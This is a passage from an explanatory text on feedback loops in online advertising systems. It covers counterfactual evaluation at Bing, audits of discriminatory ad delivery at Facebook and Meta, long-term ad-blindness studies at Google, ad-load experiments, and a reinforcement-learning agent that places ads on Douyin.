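In the advertiser loop, advertisers respond to the prices they pay by changing their bids and budgets. The reserve price in the earlier comparison of three ads raised what ad B paid from $1.00 to $1.50 per click. B's advertiser makes one sale per 50 clicks, so its cost per sale rose from $50 to $75. If a sale earns it $100, its profit per sale fell from $50 to $25, and it may well move some of its budget to another site. The publisher sees the extra revenue the same day, but sees any loss from the reduced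 budget only later.

The training loop shut out the better ad in the lock-in example. Each model learns from click records, so it learns mostly about the ads and positions that the previous model favored.

These effects build up at very different speeds. A search engine serves thousands of pages a second, and each page slightly changes the satisfaction of one user and a few advertisers. Bottou and colleagues say that the combined effect becomes measurable after a few weeks. An engineer who judges a change by its first few days will therefore tend to see the revenue it brings in but not the harm to user and advertiser satisfaction.

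The obvious remedy is a controlled experiment. The publisher randomly assigns some users to the new system and compares them with the rest for a couple of months. This works reasonably well for the user loop. Advertisers are harder to divide because each auction involves several of them. Bottou and colleagues think controlling for users and advertisers at once is probably impossible. Experiments are also slow, and engineers must fully build each proposed change before testing it, so they are tempted to look for answers in the click records they already have.

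### The second ad on the page

Bottou and colleagues give an example of how misleading those records can be. Bing's model estimated the chance of a click on an ad without taking into account the other ads on the page. The researchers considered a new model that would also use the top ad's estimate to predict clicks on the second ad.

To test whether this would help, they took three hours of Bing traffic and kept the pages with at least two ads in the main column. They sampled 2,000 pages where the model predicted less than a 15% chance of a click on the top ad, and 2,000 where it predicted 15% or more. The table shows how often people clicked on the *second* ad.

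| Estimate for the top ad | All pages | Low estimate for the second ad | High estimate for the second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% (124 of 2,000) | 5.1% (92 of 1,823) | 18.1% (32 of 176) |
| High | 7.5% (149 of 2,000) | 4.8% (71 of 1,500) | 15.6% (78 of 500) |

Over all pages, the second ad did better below a popular top ad. But second ads with low estimates and second ads with high estimates each did worse below a popular top ad than below a less popular one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

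This result is possible because the two rows contain different mixtures of pages. The second ad had a high estimate on only 9% of the pages where the top ad's estimate was low, compared with 25% of the pages where it was high. If both rows had the first row's mixture, the second ad's CTR on pages where the top ad's estimate was high would be about 5.7%, less than 6.2%.

The mixtures probably differ because users wanted different things. A person who searches for "car insurance" is probably shopping and may click on an ad in any position, while a person who searches for "common cause principle" probably isn't shopping. An intention to buy therefore raises the estimates for both ads and the number of clicks on both. Comparing only pages with similar estimates for the second ad removes much of the effect of this common cause, and the top ad then seems to take clicks from the one below it.

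An engineer who trusted the overall figures would put ordinary ads below popular ones and expect more clicks. Clicks would not increase, because rearranging the ads does not change who is searching. Microsoft's slides describe the same problem in general terms: engineers see that a feature of ads correlates with clicks, change the system to get more of that feature, and do not get more clicks.

Retraining the model with the extra input would avoid this mistake and probably make its predictions more accurate, but it could still lose money. The new model would give lower estimates for second ads on commercial searches. More of these ads would then fall below the reserve, which the publisher set while the old model was in use, and the system would move them to the less noticeable sidebar. Bottou and colleagues expect a net loss of clicks and revenue. The publisher could lower the reserve to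 compensate, but the table doesn't show by how much.

The counts are small, and none of the three differences would pass a standard test of statistical significance. Another, unrecorded common cause could also reverse the conclusion again. The table is therefore only weak evidence that popular top ads take clicks from nearby ads, though it is good evidence that click records are hard to interpret.

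### Reweighting logged choices

The difficulty goes away if chance decides which ad appears, because a random choice cannot depend on what the user wants. The Yahoo test of LinUCB relied on this when it replayed visits on which the system had picked stories entirely at random. A publisher can get by with much less randomness if it records the probability of each choice and corrects for it afterwards:

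estimated reward of the new policy = average of (logged reward × new probability ÷ old probability)

A *policy* here is a rule that gives each ad a probability of appearing in each context. Suppose the old policy shows ad A on 90% of 10,000 pages and ad B on 10%. A gets 360 clicks from 9,000 impressions, and B gets 50 from 1,000. We can use these clicks to estimate the CTR of a new policy that shows each ad half the time, without running it. B would have appeared five times as often, so each of its clicks gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. Each of A's clicks gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted total is 250 + 200 = 450 clicks, a CTR of 4.5%. This is halfway between A's 4% and B's 5%, as expected when each ad appears half the time.

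The method fails for an ad that the old policy never showed, since there are no clicks to reweight and the formula would divide by zero. It also works badly for an ad that rarely appeared. If the old policy had shown B on 0.1% of pages, B would have had about 10 impressions, and each click would have a weight of 500. B's true contribution to the new policy's CTR is 2.5 percentage points, but the estimate would be zero if B got no clicks, which is the most likely result, and 5 points if it got one.

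Bottou and colleagues deal with this by setting very large weights to zero. They got consistent results with a cutoff at the fifth-largest weight in the data. This makes the estimate too low, but they can calculate the maximum shortfall because they know roughly what share of the new policy's choices they discarded. If the possible shortfall is large, more of the same data will not help much, and the publisher needs to randomize more widely. If the sampling error is large, the publisher can collect data for longer.

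They tested the method on Bing by multiplying the reserves for the main column by a random number on each page. The average multiplier was 1, and 95% of the values were between 0.52 and 1.74. From 22 million pages collected over five weeks, they estimated how many ads, clicks and dollars per page other reserves would have produced. A separate portion of traffic ran with reserves about 18% lower, and its results matched the estimates closely. The randomization slightly increased the number of ads in the main column, but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

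They later got more precise estimates from the same data by using the fact that users see the ads but not the scores behind them. If several reserves would have produced the same page, the choice among them does not affect the user's clicks, so the weight can be the ratio of the page's probabilities under the two policies. When no ads are eligible, every reserve produces the same page, so the weight is 1.

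The test measured only immediate effects, however. Bing assigned pages, not people, to the conditions, so the same person could get a strict reserve on one search and a lax one on the next. If people had grown tired of seeing too many ads, the effect would have spread over all conditions. The estimates describe what would have happened if users and advertisers had not reacted. People's habits may change after six months under a new policy, and a log from before the change contains no clicks from people with the new habits.

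One could in principle reweight a person's whole history instead of one page, but the weights for successive choices multiply, so ten choices with a weight of 5 each have a combined weight of almost 10 million. Bottou and colleagues consider it fairly easy to model all the auctions in a half-hour session together, but practically impossible to do so for several weeks.

### Estimating slow effects

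One way around this is to maximize a measure chosen with the slow effects in mind. In another experiment, with 12 million pages over four weeks, Bottou and colleagues tuned Bing's auction to increase the estimated value of clicks to advertisers instead of the publisher's revenue. To protect users, they also limited the average number of ads in the main column. This approach makes it harder for the system to raise revenue just by raising prices. It is still a rule of thumb, because nobody measured how much future revenue the limit or the extra value to advertisers would bring.

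They also propose a more ambitious method, borrowed from physics. It assumes that the publisher changes its system slowly enough for everyone to adjust, so the market stays in *equilibrium*, a state in which no advertiser gains by changing its bid. The publisher can then use data from the present equilibrium to calculate where a very small change would move it.

The calculation assumes that each advertiser wants to maximize the value of its clicks minus what it pays for them. In equilibrium, the advertiser has raised its bid until the next few clicks cost exactly what they are worth to it. If a slightly higher bid would bring 10 more clicks and add $15 to the bill, a click must be worth about $1.50 to the advertiser.

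The publisher needs to know what would happen with slightly different bids, but it cannot change the bids at random, since advertisers expect prices based on the bids they entered. It can randomize the click estimates instead. Because the rank score is the product of bid and estimate, raising the estimate by 5% puts the same ads on the page as raising the bid by 5%. The publisher can therefore analyze the clicks as if it had changed the bid, while computing prices from the original bids and the changed estimates.

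With these values, it can estimate how each advertiser would adjust its bid to a small change in the system:

total effect = direct effect of the change + effect of the bids that advertisers change in response

The method has no data on businesses that do not currently bid but might, and it gives only a minimum value for advertisers with extremely high bids. It also assumes small changes, but a new click model may be a large change. Bottou and colleagues say that the same equations could include users if careful experiments measured how people respond to better or worse ads, but they had not done that work.

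### Who gets to see the ad

The training loop also affects people who never see a given ad. Facebook's auction uses a score that resembles the rank score. It multiplies the bid by the estimated chance that a person will take the action the advertiser wants, then adds a term for the ad's quality. Two people in the advertiser's chosen audience can therefore have very different chances of getting the ad.

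For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out how much this mattered. They ran groups of ads at the same time with the same budget and audience, and changed only the content. Facebook reported the gender of the people reached but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina to build audiences with white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They could then estimate the race of the people reached from their location.

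In one test, only the budget varied. The audience was over 55% men for ads with the smallest daily budgets and under 45% men for those with the largest. Other advertisers apparently pay more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of those auctions. This skew comes from competition between advertisers and would arise even if Facebook did not predict who would click.

Content had a much larger effect. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% men on average, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% women. The skew was there from the start of each run, before many people could have responded. When the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

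The researchers then made images so transparent that people saw a white square, while the file still contained the picture. Among all US users, the audience was 58% men for ads with hidden images of stereotypically male interests and 44% men for ads with hidden images of stereotypically female interests. Since people could not see the difference, Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would respond.

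The researchers also advertised eleven kinds of jobs, with Facebook optimizing for clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. For housing ads, the estimated share of white users ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. The researchers warn that other ads for the same jobs might reach different people.

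The audit shows that Facebook's predictions skewed delivery, but not how Facebook trained the model that made them. Facebook presumably trained it on earlier clicks, since the company used records of past ads to steer new ones. If so, the skew can reinforce itself. A lumber ad with an audience of 90% men gives the next model nine times as much data about men as about women, and a woman who would have clicked but never sees the ad cannot correct the estimate. Ali and colleagues point out that users cannot see or change the system's guess that a job does not interest them.

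### Later audits at Meta and Google

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a US Department of Justice case over discriminatory housing ads. It agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who are shown an ad with the audience eligible for it and raises or lowers the bid to bring the two closer. The system adjusts the bid and not the estimated chance of a response, so it compensates for skewed predictions without correcting them. However, a more balanced audience should also give later models more balanced data.

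In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first independent test of this system on real ads. They ran 36 pairs of ads for products such as hair care and golf, and declared one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on. They measured the share of impressions that Meta would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. For race, this share was over 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and under 10% in all 18 with it. Gender showed little skew even without the system.

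With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-care ad, both groups saw less of it, so the system had made delivery more equal partly by showing the ad to fewer people. The effect was much weaker for ads outside housing, for which the settlement set no targets. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the users shown the hair-care ad were Black. Declaring it as a housing ad reduced this share to about 43%, but declaring it as a job or credit ad reduced it only to between 55% and 60%.

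The settlement also measures equality by the number of impressions instead of the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues point out that, by this measure, a system treats men and women equally if it shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman.

The choice of reward seems to have affected who saw an ad on Google Search. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. In 2024, the agency ran two campaigns with the same ads, keywords and budget. Google's software maximized clicks in one and conversions in the other. A conversion was a second click, on a useful link on the agency's site.

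Over 31 weeks, 55.0% of the click campaign's impressions went to men, counting only people whose gender Google had inferred. Men received 48.6% of the conversion campaign's impressions, though which gender received more varied from week to week. Men had a higher click-through rate in the click campaign, while women had a slightly higher conversion rate in the conversion campaign. A system rewarded for clicks would therefore earn more reward by showing the ad to more men, even though men were no more likely to use the service.

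Corpus and Koenecke offer this only as a hypothesis, because they could not see inside Google's auction. The click rates also come from people Google had already selected, so they may not reflect how men and women in general would respond. Still, the comparison fits the earlier example in which the ad with the most clicks brought the fewest sales.

The agency then set separate ad budgets for men and women for six weeks. Men's share of impressions in the click campaign fell to 52.2%, but each impression cost more, and people whose gender Google did not know got no ads. A cheaper version that included these people left men's share at 54.7%, a change well within the margin of error.

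### Narrower choices and changed tastes

A feedback loop can narrow what one person sees as well as which group sees an ad. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two effects that people often confuse. It uses "filter bubble" for a system that shows a limited selection, and "echo chamber" for when repeated exposure changes someone's interests.

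Click records can hide the difference between a loss of interest and a narrower selection of ads. If a system stops showing some people travel ads, their travel clicks fall to zero whether or not they still want to travel. To check whether their interest had changed, the publisher would have to show them travel ads again and compare their click rate with that of similar people who had kept seeing the ads. If both groups click equally often, only the selection of ads had narrowed.

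Jiang and colleagues, who worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, study both effects in a mathematical model of one user. Each item has an interest score, and the user is more likely to click an item with a higher score. In the simplest version, a click raises the score by a small fixed amount and an impression without a click lowers it by the same amount.

With a step of 0.01, an item that starts with a 62% chance of a click gains an average of 0.62 × 0.01 − 0.38 × 0.01 = 0.0024 per impression, and one that starts at 38% loses the same amount. Each gain makes the next click more likely, so small initial differences grow. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that the system never stops showing will move without limit toward love or dislike. They call this *degeneracy*.

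A more accurate system generally speeds up degeneracy because it finds the items with the strongest appeal sooner and shows them more. In simulations with five items shown at a time, Thompson sampling and UCB both soon narrowed the display to the five items whose appeal grew fastest, though UCB took longer. Only a system that chose at random avoided this quick narrowing. Even random choice does not prevent degeneracy when the pool of items is fixed, and exploration sometimes hastens it by helping the system find the most reinforcing items.

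*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) summarizes these results as showing that random exploration of a large pool is effective against degeneracy. That is somewhat too optimistic, since a large pool mostly delays degeneracy. To rule it out in the worst case, the system must limit how often it shows any item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. Advertisers constantly supply new ads, but if a person is interested in loans in general, another loan ad is not a new item for this purpose.

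The model assumes that exposure changes interest, so its simulations cannot be used to test whether this happens to real people. The field evidence that Jiang and colleagues cite is mixed. One study of film recommendations found that people's choices narrowed over time, while a study of political content on Facebook found that users' own choices mattered more than the algorithm.

The simulated user also clicks far more readily than people click on ads. In the simplest version of the model, any item with less than a 50% chance of a click loses appeal on average each time the system shows it. Almost every real ad has a far lower chance than that, so under the same assumptions people would lose interest in nearly every ad they see.

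## Users who learn to ignore or to trust advertisements (2007 to 2026)

Some people still click on an ad after seeing thousands without clicking, so their reaction is evidently more complicated than the one in Jiang and colleagues' model. *Ad blindness* is a lasting fall in a person's readiness to look at or click ads, caused by the ads they saw before, and *ad sightedness* is a lasting rise caused the same way. Both matter to a publisher that sells clicks. If a few months of poor ads make people 5% less likely to click, the publisher loses about 5% of its clicks on every later page, including those with excellent ads.

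Google had worked since about 2007 on measuring how users learn to ignore or trust advertisements. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how its search-ads group did this. They give a shorter account in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

### Isolating what users learned

If Google shows extra ads to a random group of users for three months, their CTR may fall for two reasons. The extra ads are weaker than the ones Google was already showing, which lowers CTR from the first day, and users learn to expect less from ads. Hohnhold and colleagues found that the learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate one. The immediate effect also changes with the season and with every update to the system, and these changes can easily hide the learned effect. The researchers tried to correct for them with statistical models but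 found it basically impossible.

To solve the problem, Google changed the experiment so that both groups get the ordinary ads after the three months. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, and both now get ads from the same system, so any remaining difference in how readily they click must come from what they saw before. Google also compares the groups before the treatment begins to check that they are alike.

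This design gives no results until the treatment ends, which can take several months. A second design measures learning during the treatment, using *cookies*, small files that let a website recognize a browser. One group of cookies gets the extra ads every day. Each day, Google also shows the extra ads to a second group, newly drawn from a large pool of cookies that almost always get the ordinary ads. Both groups see the same treatment on any given day, but the first has months of experience with it and the second has almost none.

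The following numbers are invented, but they show how the comparison works.

| Users in week 12 | Ads they see today | CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | Ordinary | 5.0% |
| Drawn today | Ordinary plus extra | 4.6% |
| Treated for 12 weeks | Ordinary plus extra | 4.4% |

An ordinary experiment compares the first row with the last and finds a 12% fall in the click rate. Most of that fall is immediate, since people who have never seen the extra ads before click 8% less. The last two rows differ by 4.3%, which is the effect of what users learned in 12 weeks. If Google now gave everyone the ordinary ads, the control group would still click at a rate of 5.0%, while the treated group would click at about 4.8% until they got used to the better ads again.

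Cookies identify people imperfectly. Someone who deletes their cookies drops out of the treatment, and someone with a phone and a laptop may see both versions. Both problems would tend to make the learned effect look smaller than it is. Browsers that keep the same cookie for months may also be unusual in a way that produces a false effect, which would be more worrying. Hohnhold and colleagues consider this unlikely because ad quality predicts the size of the effect, and there is no obvious reason it should predict a flaw in cookies. They also found that stronger treatments had larger effects. Neither design measures how advertisers react, a difficulty Bottou and colleagues also had at Bing.

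*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a Microsoft paper, describes Google's approach as the one that industry uses and proposes an alternative that takes less work. The alternative estimates learning from how the effect of an ordinary experiment changes from day to day, so it does not need the daily redrawing. However, anything else that changes the effect over time, such as a holiday season, can then look like learning. According to the paper, serious errors of this kind are rare in practice.

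### The quality of past ads

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to Google's ad load and ranking. In each case, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and an exponential curve described the path reasonably well:

learned change after *t* days = *L* × (1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

*L* is the eventual change and τ (tau) determines how fast users approach it. The researchers used the same learning rate for all ten changes. People became more or less willing to click depending on the average quality of the ads they had seen. In the abstract of the 2015 paper, quality means both the relevance of the ad and the quality of its landing page.

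The curve shows how a short experiment can make a change look profitable when it will eventually lose money. Suppose that extra ads immediately raise revenue by 4%, that users eventually become 6% less willing to click, and that τ is 50 days. After two weeks, willingness to click has fallen by only 1.5%, and the publisher is still 2.5% ahead. It falls behind after about seven weeks and ends up with 2.2% less revenue than before the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 13 organizations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

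Such reversals seem to be fairly rare. Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts thought that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same direction. The exceptions they named were changes to signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive ways of making money from games, and pricing. Ad quality is close to the first of these. The experts also agreed that the effects of ad load can keep shifting after more than two months, so a short-run estimate may be badly wrong about the size of an effect even when it is right about the direction.

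Running a three-month study for every proposed change would have been far too slow, so Hohnhold and colleagues fitted simple models that predict the learned change from the quality of the ads. They had very little data because each long study produced only one data point, but the models predicted users' reactions to a fairly wide range of changes in the ads system. Reactions to changes in the page's design were much harder to predict. Google then added the predictions to the metric it uses to judge experiments, so that a two-week test could count revenue the company expected to gain or lose months later.

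In 2011 Google changed the AdWords ranking function to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, with more emphasis on how satisfied users were after the click.

The other major change was on smartphones, where the learned effects were strong. Google cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, and that Google made similar adjustments on some of the other websites where it supplies ads. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, makes the stronger claim that showing fewer ads earns less money at first but more in the end. It offers a plausible explanation, which is that a publisher showing more ads has to include worse ones, so the average quality falls and people learn to ignore ads.

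The 2015 abstract makes a weaker claim, that websites could reduce ad load with a neutral or even positive long-run effect on business. These are also a company's reports about its own decisions, and the summary includes no revenue figures.

### Future clicks in the score

An auction can account for this effect by adding a term to each ad's score for the future revenue it gains or loses. In *User Response in Ad Auctions*, Cai, Feng and colleagues (2024) derive this term mathematically. Most of them worked at Google or had been interns there.

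Cai and colleagues use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of a problem in which each action affects the situation that the decision-maker faces next. The situation here is the user's general readiness to click, which they represent as a CTR between 0 and 1. The ads on one page determine the probability of each CTR on the next page. The publisher maximizes its revenue over all future pages, giving each page's revenue γ (gamma) times the weight of the previous page's, with γ a little below 1.

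If there is one space on the page, the best policy gives the space to the ad with the highest score:

score = CTR × φ + γ × (*V* after this ad − *V* after no ad)

*V* is the total future revenue the publisher can expect from a user with a given CTR if it always chooses well. φ (phi) is the advertiser's *virtual value*, which is what a click is worth to the advertiser minus a deduction. The deduction is needed because the publisher does not know exactly what a click is worth to the advertiser and so cannot charge the full amount. For example, if every value between $0 and $1 is equally likely, an advertiser who values a click at 80 cents has a virtual value of 60 cents. If no ad has a positive score, the publisher leaves the space empty.

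Cai and colleagues give a small example. The user's CTR can be 0, ½ or 1. One advertiser has a good ad but pays almost nothing, and the other pays $1 per click for a bad ad. The publisher knows both values, so it needs no deduction. The good ad raises the user's CTR to 1. The bad ad lowers it from 1 to ½, or from ½ to 0, and a user at 0 never clicks again. To get numbers, we assume that γ is 0.9 and that an empty space leaves the CTR unchanged.

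The best policy is to show the good ad at ½ and the bad ad at 1. Starting from 1, the publisher earns $1, then nothing, then $1 that counts as 81 cents, then nothing again, and so on. This adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or $5.26. A user at ½ is one page behind, and so is worth 0.9 × $5.26, or $4.74. The scores are then:

| User's CTR | Ad | Revenue now | Change in future revenue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
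| ½ | Good | $0 | 0.9 × (5.26 − 4.74) = $0.47 | $0.47 |
| ½ | Bad | $0.50 | 0.9 × (0 − 4.74) = −$4.26 | −$3.76 |
| 1 | Good | $0 | 0.9 × (5.26 − 5.26) = $0 | $0 |
| 1 | Bad | $1.00 | 0.9 × (4.74 − 5.26) = −$0.47 | $0.53 |

A short-sighted system would show the bad ad when the user's CTR is ½, collect 50 cents and lose the user permanently. The far-sighted system shows the good ad for free, because this raises the user's CTR. Once the CTR reaches 1, it shows the bad ad, and it keeps alternating between the two, earning an average of about 50 cents per page. It builds up the user's trust so that it can profit from bad ads, which make up half of the ads it shows.

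Cai and colleagues chose extreme numbers for the example to show that a rule that ignores the user's state can do very badly. Real publishers can often find ads that are both good and profitable. Still, the example shows that a company that cares about long-term revenue may not always want its users to see good ads.

The model would also be hard to apply in full. To learn the best policy, the publisher needs to sample how users in each state react to each possible set of ads. Google's long-term studies took about three months each, so such samples would be slow to collect. Cai and colleagues describe a simpler auction that sets a different reserve price for each advertiser and guarantees at least an eighth of the best long-run revenue. However, it assumes that the publisher already knows how users react.

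### Fewer ads, slightly more time

The Google research is mostly about ad quality, and search pages with more ads also tend to have worse ones. Other experiments have changed only the number of ads, and the strongest reaction was to audio ads. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, divided almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora into nine groups for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. People who got more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to still be listening in the final month. The effect was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have found.

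Ads on a social feed should provoke a weaker reaction than audio ads, because people can scroll past them and they don't stop the music. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a small random share of its users, to check that its systems are working as expected. The company assigns people to this group when they sign up and does not tell them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed users from this group and users who saw ads in 13 countries in 2022. In the week before the survey, the users who saw ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those in the nearly ad-free group.

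Economists express such reactions as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in time spent divided by the percentage change in ad load. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an elasticity of 0.094 in the nine-year experiment. If the relationship is proportional, 10% more ads would reduce the time users spend on Facebook by about 1%.

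Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran an experiment without Facebook's help. They recruited 1,810 US users, who installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw and did. The extension changed nothing for the first six weeks, then began hiding most ads for one group but not for a control group. Hiding ads reduced the group's ad load by 82% but increased their active time by only 6%, or about 40 seconds a day, which gives an elasticity of 0.07.

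The 6% was not statistically significant in the preregistered analysis. Increases were significant in two other analyses that gave less weight to a few extremely heavy users, with an estimated elasticity of 0.16 in one. People did not react much more over time, even after 19 weeks.

The sample may have been unusually tolerant of ads. The researchers recruited through ads on Facebook, so every participant had noticed and clicked on at least one ad, and people with ad blockers would not have seen the invitation. The extension also worked only in desktop browsers. But the nine-year experiment covered ordinary users on all devices and found nearly the same elasticity.

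### Other people's ads

Another group in the 2026 experiment saw as many ads as before, but the extension replaced ads that Facebook had chosen for them with ads that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. For their control group, the extension used the same technical procedure to replace each ad with itself.

Clicks on ads fell by 0.25 standard deviations in the first six weeks. (A standard deviation measures how much a quantity normally varies, in this case the number of ads a person clicks in a day.) Time on Facebook did not change significantly in those six weeks, but over the full 19 weeks active time was 1.7 minutes a day (13%) lower than in the control group. The delay fits Google's finding that people adjust gradually to the quality of the ads they see, and it means that a two-week test would have shown the drop in clicks but not the drop in use.

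People therefore seem to have minded irrelevant ads more than ads as such. Showing them ads chosen for other people reduced their time on Facebook by more than showing almost no ads would have increased it. The comparison is rough because the two groups had different controls and the estimates are imprecise, but it supports the idea that a well-chosen ad in a feed is only a small nuisance, or sometimes a help.

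Facebook kept choosing ads for these users, and the extension recorded its choices before replacing them, so the researchers could check whether the replacements affected what Facebook chose. For each ad, they compared the user's age, sex, race, education and income with those of the people who normally saw that advertiser's ads. The ads these users saw matched them 11% worse than in the control group, and the ads Facebook selected for them matched 1.5% worse.

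Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that Facebook's system updated its estimate of users' preferences as they interacted with other people's ads. If so, about a seventh of the error that the researchers introduced carried over into the system's own choices. The effect is small, but it is a training loop observed in the field, although the researchers set it off on purpose. The experiment does not show whether people's interests changed or only Facebook's estimate of them.

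The system's choice of *how many* ads to show did not react in the same way. When the extension hid the ads, people's recorded clicks on them fell by 58%. From Facebook's side, these users may well have looked like people who had suddenly gone blind to ads. It went on supplying them with practically the same ad load for 19 weeks. (Facebook might have registered that the ads never appeared on the screen, in which case it had less reason to respond.)

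### How far self-interest protects users

Some of this evidence supports an optimistic view of ad-selection systems. The publisher bears the whole loss if people stop clicking or visiting, so one that plans ahead has a reason to protect its users even without regulation. Google found a way to measure this loss, included it in the reward and halved its mobile ad load.

Facebook saw a similar effect in its feed. Sigerson and colleagues describe a random group of users for whom Facebook switched off several quality filters. The most important filters targeted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were more active than users who kept the filters, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active.

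Facebook also seems to show fewer ads to people whom ads would drive away. Participants in the 2026 experiment had an average ad load of about 13% in their feeds, and lasting differences between users accounted for two-thirds of the daily variation. Users predicted to be more sensitive to ads than average had loads nearly 2 percentage points lower than the rest.

The best evidence that ads don't make users much worse off comes from how much money people would accept to give up Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each of 53,166 people a single amount, from $5 to $100 in the US, to stay off it for a month, and carried out a random 2% of the choices so that people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. The difference was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads from a loss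 of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25. They also cite a field experiment on a search engine by Sahni and Zhang, in which people who saw more ads were more satisfied than people who saw 17% fewer.

In simulations by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, Facebook makes about as much profit from ads as it would from subscriptions, and users get more out of the service with ads because they mind paying far more than seeing ads. The researchers conclude that exploiting consumers does not seem to be why advertising persists.

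This is a strong argument against the view that ads in general make these services much worse. It is a weaker argument that self-interest will keep companies from making them worse, because companies are restrained only to the extent that users react. On a search page, Google loses money when a person learns to ignore ads, even if they keep searching. A social network has much less to lose from showing too many ads if people keep scrolling anyway. With an elasticity of 0.07, doubling the ad load would reduce the time people spend on the service by about 7%, so they would still see 86% more ads. With an elasticity of 0.16, they would see 68% more.

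The effect of ads on users' time gives Facebook little reason to stop adding them, though other things presumably limit their number, such as falling prices and click rates as advertisers compete for the same attention. The experiments compared normal ad loads with lower ones, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their results to higher ones. In the model that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues use, the most profitable policy shows the most ads to the people who change their time on the platform least in response. That group includes people who do not mind ads, and probably also people who mind them but have nowhere else to find their friends.

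Even a strong reaction would protect only what the publisher measures, usually clicks, time or return visits. None of these is the same as welfare. In the nine-year experiment, people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook but valued it about as much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the ads may have led them to other sites. In the 2026 experiment, neither hiding nor replacing ads significantly changed the payment people would accept to leave the platform, although replacing ads eventually cut their active time by 13%.

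Measures of use can also rise when a service gets worse. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out that people search more when a search engine gives them poor results, until they give up on it. A system that optimizes for the long term would avoid that mistake, but it might also keep people coming back in ways that do them no good.

The 2026 survey estimates of what people would accept are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The nine-year experiment is far more precise overall, but less precise for single countries. Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in slides also called *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, give US medians of $52.90 without ads and $48.53 with them, and the confidence interval includes a loss of $12.82, almost a quarter of the service's value. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and another had done so during the research.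 People who had already quit Facebook could not take part, but users in the two groups had been members for similar lengths of time, which suggests that ads had not driven many away.

The slides also mention that a full account of welfare would have to include what people buy after clicking on an ad. Someone who overpaid for a coffee grinder because of a Facebook ad, and never found out it was cheaper elsewhere, would have no reason to ask for less money to stay off Facebook.

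## Learners that can gain by changing the user (2015 to 2026)

The publisher in Cai and colleagues' model already knows how each ad changes a user's readiness to click, but a learning system has to find this out from experience. *Reinforcement learning* methods learn by trial which actions bring the most reward over time, including actions that bring reward only through their later effects. Unlike a contextual bandit, a reinforcement learner can therefore gain reward by changing the user. If its reward is a count of clicks, that reward does not distinguish a person who has learned to trust good ads from one who has picked up a costly habit.

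### An agent that places ads in a video feed

In *DEAR*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2019) designed a reinforcement learner for Douyin, a Chinese short-video app owned by ByteDance, where four of the seven researchers worked. Douyin recommends videos in lists of six. For each list, the learner decides whether to insert an ad, which ad to insert, and where. An ad can go in any of seven positions, and the researchers treat "no ad" as an eighth.

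The agent takes into account which videos and ads the person has recently watched, what is on the current list, and details such as the type of phone. After each list it receives a reward:

reward = revenue from the ad + α × (1 if the person goes on to the next list, −1 if they leave)

In the experiments, leaving counted as 0 instead of −1. The engineers choose α. When Zhao and colleagues raised α, people stayed longer and the ads earned less.

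The agent then estimates a *Q-value* for each combination of ad and position. This is the reward it can expect now plus the discounted reward from the rest of the session, provided that it chooses well from then on:

Q = reward now + γ × highest Q for the next list

Zhao and colleagues set the discount γ at 0.95, so a reward ten lists later counts for about 60% of an immediate one. They trained a neural network to satisfy this equation, using records of what Douyin's existing system showed in a million sessions in March 2019 and how people responded.

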